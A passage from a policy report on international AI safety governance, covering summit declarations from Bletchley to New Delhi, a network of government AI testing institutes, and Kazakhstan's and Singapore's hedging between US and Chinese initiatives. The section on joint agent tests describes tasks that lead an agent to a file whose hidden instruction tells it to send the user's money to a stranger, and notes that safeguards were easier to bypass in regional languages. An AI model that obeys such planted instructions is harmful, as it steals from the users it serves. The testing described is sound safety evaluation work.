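The pledge also favours countries that have a developer. Companies are supposed to take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and to share with them details that the companies cannot publish. This gave South Korea and the UAE a possible source of information about frontier models, though only those built by their own firms. Kazakhstan and Malaysia had no company among the original 16 and gained nothing comparable. The pledge placed no duty on the South Korean or Emirati government,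 and the later conduct of the two countries' companies is better evidence of its effect than the announcement.

### Paris

France and India co-chaired the third summit, which dealt with jobs, energy and access to AI as well as safety. At the AI Action Summit (2025), 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The official list has 60 names, though press and think-tank counts range from 61 to 64. A footnote in the French version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), limits the statement to civilian uses, in line with the earlier summits. The statement is separate from the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

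The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities. They commended the work at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not repeat any of the dangers ministers had named nine months earlier. The paragraph on trust and safety mentions only one specific risk, to the integrity of information. The practical results were a platform for public-interest AI, founded by nine countries, and plans for observatories to study AI's effects on work and energy use. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI risks.

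The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, for reasons that CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes as very different. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", and the government also thought it did too little about national security. US Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, warned against "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025), and VOV World's *US, UK refuse to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) quoted a call for international rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it.

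The statement would not have regulated any American company, so the United States was presumably objecting to its general direction or to the other signatories. China had signed, and Vance told other leaders not to cooperate on AI with authoritarian regimes.

Most American partners signed anyway, including Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. This is a rare case of middle powers publicly differing from Washington on an AI text that Beijing supported. They risked little, since the statement required nothing of them.

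### New Delhi

The fourth summit's declaration appeared a day late, on Saturday 21 February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it, including the United States and China. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list from the AI Impact Summit (2026) now has 92 names: 90 countries (including the United Kingdom), the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development.

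The New Delhi declaration covers access to computing and models, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency, which suited India's aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Its section on security supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and recognises a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use. The endorsers mostly "take note" of such projects without promising to join them. The declaration does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

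The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to European delegates on 10 February, matches the final version almost word for word, so nobody removed stronger safety language at the last minute to win over the Americans. The draft was already marked as revised, however, and negotiators may have cut such language earlier.

Britain signed the New Delhi declaration a year after refusing to sign the Paris statement. In 2025 it said the Paris statement was too vague on governance and too weak on security. The New Delhi text was no better on either, so that reason alone cannot explain both decisions.

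### The texts compared

The table sets the four government texts beside the company pledge.

| Text | Catastrophic risk | Testing before release | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm possible, through misuse or loss of control | Supports safety testing but sets no time for it | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety; encouragement to be transparent |
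| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Severe risks from chemical and biological weapons and from models that evade oversight | Supports outside evaluations and common guidelines but sets no time for them | Repeats developers' "particular responsibility"; plans for risk thresholds |
| 2025 Paris statement | None named | Nothing | Nothing new; notes the earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None named | Nothing; a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | Nothing; supports voluntary measures led by industry |
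| Company pledge, Seoul 2024 | Each company defines intolerable risk for itself | Risk assessment before deployment | Publish a safety framework; do not deploy if risks stay above the threshold |

Governments did not agree at any of these summits that developers must test frontier models before releasing them. They came closest at Seoul, where they accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations. Only the company pledge specifies an assessment before deployment, and companies can meet it largely by doing the assessment themselves.

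### Ten middle powers and their signatures

Britain listed the countries "represented", France listed signatories and India listed endorsers, but all three count as signing here. "Not listed" means only that the country's name is missing from the list.

| Country | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Not listed | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
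| Singapore | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| India | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Brazil | Signed | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
| Indonesia | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Malaysia | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| UAE | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Qatar | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
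| Saudi Arabia | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| *United States* | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| *China* | Signed | Not listed | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are of little use for identifying hedging because both the United States and China signed them. The Seoul and Paris declarations are more useful because only one of the two powers signed each, the United States at Seoul and China at Paris. Singapore, India, Indonesia, South Korea and the UAE signed both of these. Brazil and Kazakhstan signed only the Paris declaration, and Saudi Arabia signed only the Seoul one.

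The evidence does not support calling the five states that signed both texts hedgers, or placing the other three nearer to one power. Australia, Canada, Germany and Japan also signed both, and as treaty allies of the United States they cannot really hedge on Goh's definition. Kazakhstan had not been at Bletchley and may never have been invited to Seoul. Saudi Arabia's record matches the American one exactly, but so do those of Israel and the Philippines, and a state missing from the list of signatories did not necessarily refuse to sign.

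Malaysia's absence from all four lists is the oddest, because it was evidently willing to work on AI safety at one of the summits. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, records that Australia and Malaysia jointly chaired official side events in Paris on safe and responsible AI in their region.

### Why the list grew

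The list of signatories may have grown because concern about AI safety spread to more governments, or because the texts became easier to sign. The raw totals seem to support the second explanation, since 28 and 27 countries signed the two texts that name severe risks, while 58 and 90 signed the two that name none. But the totals exaggerate the growth in support, and some of that growth is unrelated to the wording.

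Much of the jump at Paris came from how EU members were listed. The EU signed all four texts, but only six of its member states were listed individually at Bletchley, compared with all 27 at Paris. Excluding EU members, the number of countries was 22 at both Bletchley and Seoul, 31 at Paris and 63 at New Delhi. By far the largest increase came at New Delhi, whose text contains the least about safety.

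Who signed also depended on who was invited. Bletchley was a small meeting for selected governments, while people from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit. A country absent in 2023 may have been willing to sign a warning about catastrophic harm, and these lists don't show how many of New Delhi's newcomers would have done so.

Following the same governments from one summit to the next avoids this problem. Of the ten middle powers in the table, seven signed at Bletchley, six at Seoul, seven at Paris and eight at New Delhi, so participation rose only slightly. Of the 28 countries that signed the strong Bletchley text, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the weak New Delhi one.

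The best evidence that wording mattered comes from the United States, which refused the Paris statement but accepted the New Delhi one a year later under the same administration. The Paris text included a commitment to avoid market concentration and support for a UN dialogue on AI governance. The New Delhi text omits both and adds respect for national sovereignty and repeated assurances that everything is voluntary. Those changes fit Vance's complaint about regulation, although relations with the host may have mattered too.

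There is some evidence for the other explanation, that concern had spread. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration a year late, when it could easily have stayed out. The 36 countries that signed at Paris but were not on the original Bletchley list also commended the earlier safety summits, though only in a single sentence. But if concern had spread widely, more countries would probably have signed the Bletchley text late, and New Zealand was still the only one that had when the UK government updated its page in February 2025.

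So the list grew mainly because the hosts invited more countries and asked less of them. Governments may still care about severe risks, since a country can endorse a development text at one meeting and fund model testing at home. The texts on testing, which fewer countries joined, are a better guide to which governments wanted to do that work. Of the ten middle powers in the table, only Singapore and South Korea joined the testing group at Bletchley and signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul. In the AI Seoul Summit (2024) statement of intent, the same group commended the creation of government-backed AI safety bodies, which need staff and money.

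## AI safety institutes and their international network

Nine countries and the European Union have linked their government-backed AI safety institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members include Singapore, South Korea and Kenya, but not China. Because the network's work is technical, a state might be able to contribute to AI safety through it without appearing to choose a side.

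### How an institute tests a model

To test whether a model could help someone break into computer systems, an institute's staff choose tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable practice system. They give the model tools, for example a command line, and adjust its instructions and settings until it performs as well as it can. Without this step, called elicitation, a dangerous model can look harmless. The staff then run each task several times, score the results, and read the logs to see whether the model failed or the test was broken. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members broadly agree on this approach and on publishing enough of the method for others to repeat a test.

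Good tests depend on access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) draws on a standard under which evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to a model, and ideally can examine its internal workings. They also need enough time and the freedom to choose their methods. An institute can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, but to test a closed model, or any model before release, it needs the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to provide access.

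Testing models can take a lot of computing. In the network's 2025 cybersecurity tests, each attempt at a task could use 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With 119 tasks and ten attempts at each, one set of results for one model could take almost three billion tokens. The work also requires software engineers, security specialists, statisticians and, for tests in several languages, native speakers.

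### The British institute and the smaller ones

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Leading developers let it test models before release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

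Figures for the other institutes are patchy. Those below for Singapore, Canada and South Korea come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unsigned web page, and the Australian one comes from a personal blog, hey.paris, so they indicate only rough size. They fit an October 2024 estimate that most institutes had about $10 million a year, which the personal site veda.ng attributes to CSIS.

| Institute | Money | Staff | Can it compel developers? |
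|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | No |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | No reliable figure | No |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | No reliable figure | No |
| South Korea | No reliable figure | Over 30 | No |
| Australia | A$29.9 million committed | No reliable figure | No |
| Kenya | No reliable figure | A permanent team | No |
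| EU AI Office | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Yes, since August 2026 |

Singapore and Canada each spend roughly a tenth as much as Britain on their AI safety institutes. Unlike the other institutes, the EU's AI Office has the legal power to inspect and fine developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute, but this legal basis does not by itself give the institute the power to demand access to a model.

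Even the British institute gets access to models by agreement, through direct relationships mostly with American companies. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government, while ministers were still only exploring stronger legal protections. A middle power with a tenth of the money and no such relationships gets much less from having an institute, whatever its diplomatic position.

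### From San Francisco to Seoul

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its experts first met in San Francisco that November. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the initial members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership has not changed since. Germany and Italy signed the statement of intent at Seoul but did not join, and Kenya is the only member that did not sign it.

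By mid-2025 the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes did the same in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the network's change of name to its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator.

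Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance's four subjects: defining what a test is for, making results comparable, improving elicitation, and keeping good logs. The guidance is for outside organisations that test models on behalf of governments and businesses, and it creates no duties for developers. It builds on a guide from NIST, the American standards agency.

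### The joint test of AI agents

The members have published the results of three joint testing exercises. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, in which Singapore led a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks, and every member except the United States took part. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records that members released the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

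*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The institutes assembled 156 fraud and leak tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others began with a harmless request but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

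Singapore ran the tasks on two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human annotators judged the same runs.

| | Average | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, share of tasks passed | 46% | 33–57% |
| Model B, share of tasks passed | 23% | 14–35% |
| Humans and first AI judge disagreed | not given | 15–36% |
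| Humans and second AI judge disagreed | not given | 23–41% |

These pass rates look alarming partly because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or carrying it out badly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The Canadian team concluded that agents working in Farsi sometimes seemed better at resisting hidden instructions than agents working in English only because they were less able to carry out the instructions. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

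In the cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two other models on two sets of hacking puzzles. With the standard instructions, Model E solved about 68% of the easier set and 11% of the harder one, and Model F solved 57% and 8%. Logs from the easier set showed signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

### Where the teams' methods disagreed

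The French team considered a single pass rate extremely hard to interpret, because success means refusal in one task and completion in another. It also objected to instructions that asked the AI judges to work out whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew. It wrote alternative instructions that also asked whether the agent's tools had worked, and tried them on a different model. Knowing whether the tools worked helps to distinguish an agent that refuses to do harm from one that tries and fails.

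The South Korean team varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found that it made no significant difference to how safely Model A behaved. The cybersecurity teams found that it did affect one model's success, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which. They show Model E getting worse at high temperatures in their detailed analysis but name Model F in their summary. The detailed analysis is more believable, since several of its measurements agree. A smaller mismatch appears in the other set of tests, where the Canadian team gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57% and the French team as 60%.

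The scores are no guide to the models of late 2026, but the members were mainly comparing methods. They found that capable institutes working from shared materials can still get different results. If two rival powers each certified models by their own methods, a middle power would need its own experts to tell whether a disagreement came from the model or the tests.

Members did not gain that expertise equally. Adan and colleagues recorded each institute's role in the three exercises and found that Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all of them. South Korea ran models in one, and there is no record of Kenya or Canada running any. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them. The AI judges in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. It is unclear from the published records whether Kenya and Canada chose this role or lacked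 the means for a larger one, though Adan and colleagues found no public sign that Kenya's institute has its own computing power.

### Which hedging states are inside

Seven of the network's ten members have also joined Pax Silica: Australia, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada, France and Kenya have not. None of the 20 identified signatories of the WAICO agreement belongs to the network, although Kenya could be among the unnamed African founders. Singapore, which has an invitation from WAICO, is the member most clearly keeping both options open.

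Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kazakhstan are outside the network and have signed the WAICO agreement. India, the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are also outside it, although India has announced its own institute. This report treats their absence as an open position rather than a refusal.

Some states outside the network can still take part in safety testing. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) describes a separate Singaporean exercise in 2025 that covered nine Asia-Pacific countries, more than belong to the network from that region. Testers found it easier to get past models' safeguards in regional languages than in English. A government that wants the technical benefit without membership could join such exercises.

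### China's counterpart

China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research bodies launched around the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas Britain built a single government laboratory. One of the association's main purposes is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes.

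The association does not belong to the network, and Adan and colleagues record no Chinese institute in any of the joint exercises. Individual members do have contact with China. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the British institute with keeping the UK in touch with both the United States and China. Britain is not hedging, since it is an American treaty ally, but its contacts suggest that technical bodies can keep talking when their governments are rivals.

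### Whether testing is neutral

Technical cooperation suits a hedging state because a government can check a translation or count failed attempts without endorsing an American or Chinese view of AI. The agent exercise also did not name the models, which spared governments from publicly failing either power's products. Ajay writes in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital* that most Asian governments avoid taking sides in the American–Chinese race and know that they have no leverage over computing power, so many in Southeast Asia have turned to verifying and accrediting models instead.

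The network's membership is less neutral than its work. China is absent, most members are American security partners, and NIST (2026) states that the American institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. Joining therefore mildly signals closeness to Washington and its allies. But membership has not forced Singapore to turn down WAICO, and Singapore did its largest joint testing exercise without the Americans. So far, a state has been able to do serious safety work in the network while keeping its political options open. It is unknown whether a WAICO signatory could do the same, because no government is known to have tried.

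The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay in the network, though it is impossible to know whether it would have left otherwise. Measurement is a less contentious purpose than safety for an American administration that dislikes regulation, and the United States hosted the meeting at which the name changed. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the dropped word in its headline, and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* treated the change as one of mandate as well as name.

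In a substantive change, members now justify their work largely by trust and adoption. At San Diego, participants left open whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, a question that would once have been an odd one for safety institutes. None of the four subjects in the 2026 guidance concerns which test results should stop a model's release, although ministers at Seoul in 2024 had planned to propose thresholds for severe risk.

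The network's members published three joint tests in its first eight months, and Adan and colleagues found no more by October 2026. The pause began before the network was renamed, so the new name did not cause it. In November 2026, the signatories of the Paris Declaration nonetheless gave the network a role.

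## Kazakhstan: a member of both the American and the Chinese initiatives

Kazakhstan has signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the WAICO agreement. It does not belong to the network of testing institutes, and none of that network's members is known to have signed both. Kazakhstan has about 21 million people and earns roughly half its export income from oil. Kassenova (2026), in *Kazakhstan*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the country a "lightweight" by conventional measures of capability but says it has recently begun to present itself as a middle power.

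Kazakhstan's double membership continues an older policy of hedging. Kukeyeva's *From Balancing to Active Hedging* argues that the war in Ukraine pushed the country to hedge more actively after 2022. The article traces this policy in the country's relations with Russia, China, Europe, the United States, the Turkic states and the Gulf.

### From Washington to Shanghai

Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, signed every document for Kazakhstan. On 25 June 2026 he signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington, along with the separate statement on AI opportunity. Kazakhstan was the first country in its region to join, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Madiyev expected investment, technology transfer and new industries such as semiconductors and batteries, according to a staff report in The Astana Times,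 *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026). Jacob Helberg, who leads the coalition, cited Kazakhstan's critical minerals and its position on the Middle Corridor, the trade route across the Caspian Sea.

Three weeks later, on 16 July, Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev addressed China's main AI conference there the next day. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general.

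Tokayev called the creation of WAICO "a decision of historic significance" and offered to host its first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia, according to the presidential office's account of his speech (Akorda, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). He also proposed a "Digital Bridge" with China to speed up online trade.

### How the exclusivity warning has worked in practice

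Four weeks after the Shanghai signing, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning partners against joining rival initiatives. The draft is undated, but Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* cites Reuters as saying officials prepared it in June. If so, they were considering an exclusivity rule at about the time they welcomed Kazakhstan, and before Kazakhstan signed anything in Shanghai.

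Kazakhstan did not choose between the American and Chinese initiatives. bne IntelliNews reported in *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) that both Kazakhstan and neighbouring Uzbekistan were resisting the idea by late August. In October the State Department stated the rule publicly but did not name a penalty. On 9 November Allen Alekeyev wrote in an opinion article for The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), that the government had not commented publicly and was still working with both sides.

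Business with American companies continued too. On 2 October, seven weeks after the Reuters report, two Kazakh telecoms companies signed an initial data-centre agreement with the local arm of Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia.

On the same day, Tokayev suggested that a voluntary accord on AI safety, just signed at the White House by President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, could become the basis for a UN treaty. He named it the "Washington Model". The proposal fits a longer effort to please Trump, and may have had little to do with the warning or with making up for joining WAICO. The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Seeks to Take Trump's AI 'Washington Model' Global* (2026) notes that Tokayev had already endorsed Trump's "common-sense policies" in July, before the draft letter became public.

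Kazakhstan's one possible loss came on 15 November, when ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration without it. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", Bureaucracy Times reported, but Kazakhstan's late entry does not fully explain its absence. India, Qatar and the UAE signed the declaration, though none was among the coalition's first seven signatories. Most of the coalition's other members were also absent, and there is no evidence that Washington left Kazakhstan out because of WAICO.

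No other state has clearly joined both bodies since, and Alekeyev still knew of none in November. Uzbekistan has signed the WAICO agreement and wants closer cooperation with the United States, but it is not in Pax Silica. Qatar's status is less certain. Dana Omirgazy's *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026), another Astana Times article, lists Qatar among the governments that signed in Shanghai, which would make it a member of both. But RUSI, writing three months later, counted only Kazakhstan. Qatar also signed the San Francisco Declaration three weeks after the State Department's public warning appeared in the press, which a WAICO founder would have been very unlikely to do. The article is probably mistaken, although the official announcements name too few founders to settle the question.

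### Who supplies what

Kazakhstan depends most on the United States for chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 processors, and the first started late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. That delay began in late 2024, long before Kazakhstan joined either initiative. Washington can therefore delay a Kazakh project through ordinary licensing, without any letter about rival initiatives.

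The next project, a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city, is far larger. The AI ministry and Kazakhtelecom, the national telecoms company, signed framework agreements for it with Firebird in June 2026. RUSI reports a planned investment of $10 billion and a target of 100,000 graphics processors, including Nvidia's newest types. Construction has begun, and Madiyev plans to bring 186 megawatts of capacity into service in 2027, less than a fifth of the one gigawatt the government eventually wants. Most of the $10 billion is still only planned, and the processors will presumably need American export permission.

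Kazakhstan has more choice in models. Developers built its two flagship Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, on open weights from the American company Meta, and a third, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI. Teachers across the country use OpenAI's products under licence, and Google has agreed to run part of its cloud network from Astana. The US government could restrict the OpenAI and Google services, but it could not recall open weights that Kazakh developers have already downloaded.

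China's share is harder to measure. Kazakh officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune. This figure covers every sector, so it reveals little about AI investment and is not comparable with the $10 billion planned for Ekibastuz. The Turkish research centre ANKASAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia* concludes that China still dominates the region's digital landscape and that multi-vector diplomacy has not yet diversified it. That may be true of digital infrastructure in general, but for advanced AI computing Kazakhstan plainly depends on the United States.

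Kazakhstan can offer minerals in return. It produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators that year, second only to Canada. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), which gives these figures, also describes a planned plant for 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal that chipmakers use. Washington would therefore lose something by cutting Kazakhstan off. But Kazakhstan's leverage is limited because it needs the income from selling its uranium.

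### What Kazakhstan has committed to on safety

Kazakhstan's AI law, the first in Central Asia, came into force on 18 January 2026. Binding law is the highest of the three grades of commitment, so the law would be a stronger commitment than any summit declaration if it covered severe risks from frontier models.

The duty that most clearly affects the large developers is the requirement that owners of AI systems label synthetic content. A label can help someone recognise a faked video, but it does not show whether a model could help an attacker break into a power grid. Even this duty depends partly on foreign companies. Alekeyev points out that American firms own most of the widely used models and that Kazakhstan has to negotiate with them over labels and deepfakes.

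Tokayev has called for a risk-based approach, with requirements that are "strict, but not excessive" where safety, rights and vital interests are involved. Risk-based laws commonly sort AI systems by use, with heavier duties in fields such as medicine or policing. A frontier model has many uses, and its danger comes from its capabilities, so a risk-based law can fail to cover that danger without separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those in the European Union. There is no good evidence that Kazakhstan makes developers test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, so it remains unproven whether its law addresses frontier risk.

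The evidence for a testing body is just as thin. Omirgazy's list of what the country had built for AI by July included the law, a presidential council, a supercomputer, language models and an international AI centre, but no institute for testing models. In October Tokayev told the new Qazaq AI Research University to concentrate on problems in industrial production, as Omirgazy reported in *Tokayev Urges AI-Driven Industrial Transformation, Proposes 'Washington Model' for Global AI Governance* (2026). He also named "repeated testing" among the obstacles that keep promising industrial systems from advancing after the pilot stage. He was talking about factories, not frontier models, but the remark gives some idea of his priorities.

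Kazakhstan's statements at the UN are general. Tokayev told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his country would take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to help ensure safety and inclusivity (Usmanova, 2025, *Kazakhstan to integrate AI across economy and public services*). At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, Madiyev argued that cooperation should be based on inclusivity and interoperability. Neither statement commits Kazakhstan to anything that another government could check.

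Tokayev was more specific in Shanghai, where he warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than people's collective ability to understand, evaluate and govern them. He asked for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems, and for a permanent expert platform on regulation. He named cyber threats, deepfakes and digital fraud as dangers, but not biological weapons or loss of control. Common testing standards would still be useful for frontier safety, but they do not appear in the official summaries of the WAICO agreement.

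The White House accord that he later praised also contains more on safety than Pax Silica. It relies on internal controls, dedicated monitoring, independent outside assessments and oversight by company boards. But it is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Kazakhstan has no company at the frontier, so it could recommend the accord to other countries without changing anything domestically.

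### Hedging over suppliers and over rules

The table applies the first part of the test, position, to Kazakhstan's dealings with the two powers.

| | With the United States | With China |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Pax Silica and the AI opportunity statement | WAICO, as a founder |
| Chips | Nvidia H200s in both national supercomputers | None in the national supercomputers |
| Investment | Ekibastuz project, planned at $10 billion | $2.8 billion in 2025, across all sectors |
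| Language models | KazLLM and Sherkala, on Meta's weights | AlemLLM, with 01.AI |
| Rules for AI | Proposes the White House accord as the basis for a UN treaty | Hopes that WAICO will become a "vital pillar" of AI governance |

Kazakhstan is hedging on supply. It has joined both powers' initiatives and draws money and models from both, which broadly meets Kuik's conditions. But if Washington refused a licence for the Ekibastuz processors, Kazakhstan would have no obvious second supplier that could fill the order with equally advanced chips.

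Kazakhstan has also supported both the United States and China on safety rules. Within three months, Tokayev presented the Chinese-led organisation as a future pillar of global governance and an American accord as the model for a global treaty. Supporting both leaves open whose standards Kazakhstan would follow. This is a light hedge at most, since Kazakhstan gave up nothing to do it. The second part of the test is what a country gives up, and nearly everything described here is a signature or a speech. The exception is a law whose effect on frontier models is unproven.

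Kazakhstan therefore hedges over suppliers and, to a lesser extent, over who will write the rules. It has accepted hardly any safety duties from the United States or China, so it is not hedging between two sets of them.

### A voice in the rules, or a precarious position

Madiyev defended WAICO membership partly as a chance to "help shape international AI rules". Alekeyev builds on this argument with political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to set the framework within which other states must act. The United States and China already hold that power over chips and models, but Kazakhstan has a better chance of influencing rules and institutions, which are still forming. On 6 November, Kazakhstan presented its own AI security agenda to Central Asian leaders and King Abdullah II of Jordan when the Aqaba Process, a Jordanian security forum, met in the region for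 the first time.

Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard's Davis Center, told the Associated Press that Kazakhstan benefits from both powers' investment but is in a "very precarious spot". Masalimova added that "everyone is hedging" and that Kazakhs do not want to have to choose between the two. Korolev's model supports the worry that Kazakhstan's position is precarious, because the country lacks a protective option for its most advanced chips.

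The evidence that Kazakhstan is vulnerable is currently stronger than the evidence that it is influential. It has already had to wait for an American licence, and no international AI rule can yet be traced to a Kazakh proposal. A seat beside Xi and an offer to host a meeting show that Beijing values its participation, but not that Beijing will let it draft standards. Kazakhstan can still be both vulnerable and influential. Both powers listen to it because they want its minerals and its signature, and it would lose much of that attention if it chose one of them.

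Tokayev has promised to present his ideas on international AI cooperation at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. A UN treaty based on the Washington Model would require China to start from an accord among American companies. It would also require the United States, which voted against the UN's scientific panel in February, to accept a larger role for the UN.

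## Singapore: inside the American coalition, undecided on the Chinese one

Singapore has signed the Pax Silica Declaration but has neither accepted nor refused a place in WAICO. It gave its fullest explanation on 9 September 2026, when Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, answered a parliamentary question from MP Neo Kok Beng about how Singapore was positioning itself toward the two bodies.

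Teo's remarks were noncommittal, according to the transcript from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026). She said Singapore had received an invitation from WAICO and would consider it "alongside our broader engagements with China" and other AI initiatives. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no position on either body. Singapore would decide whether to join any initiative based on the initiative's aims, their shared interests, and how well it fitted with what Singapore was already doing. Teo thought it "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons between individual initiatives", because the overall relationship with each partner mattered more.

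Nearly all of Teo's answer keeps Singapore's options open. Teo set no date for a decision, and the criteria are broad enough to justify either joining or declining. Neo had asked about both Pax Silica and WAICO, but Teo did not mention that Singapore had already signed the former. Teo carefully balanced the examples, citing a Cyber Dialogue with the United States, a Digital Policy Dialogue with China, and a UN-linked commission with members from both countries. If initiatives should not be compared one to one, joining Pax Silica while staying out of WAICO does not amount to choosing a side. This is close to the middle position that Goh describes.

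Teo also had a reasonable point, because the two bodies do different work and a country could sensibly want one without the other.

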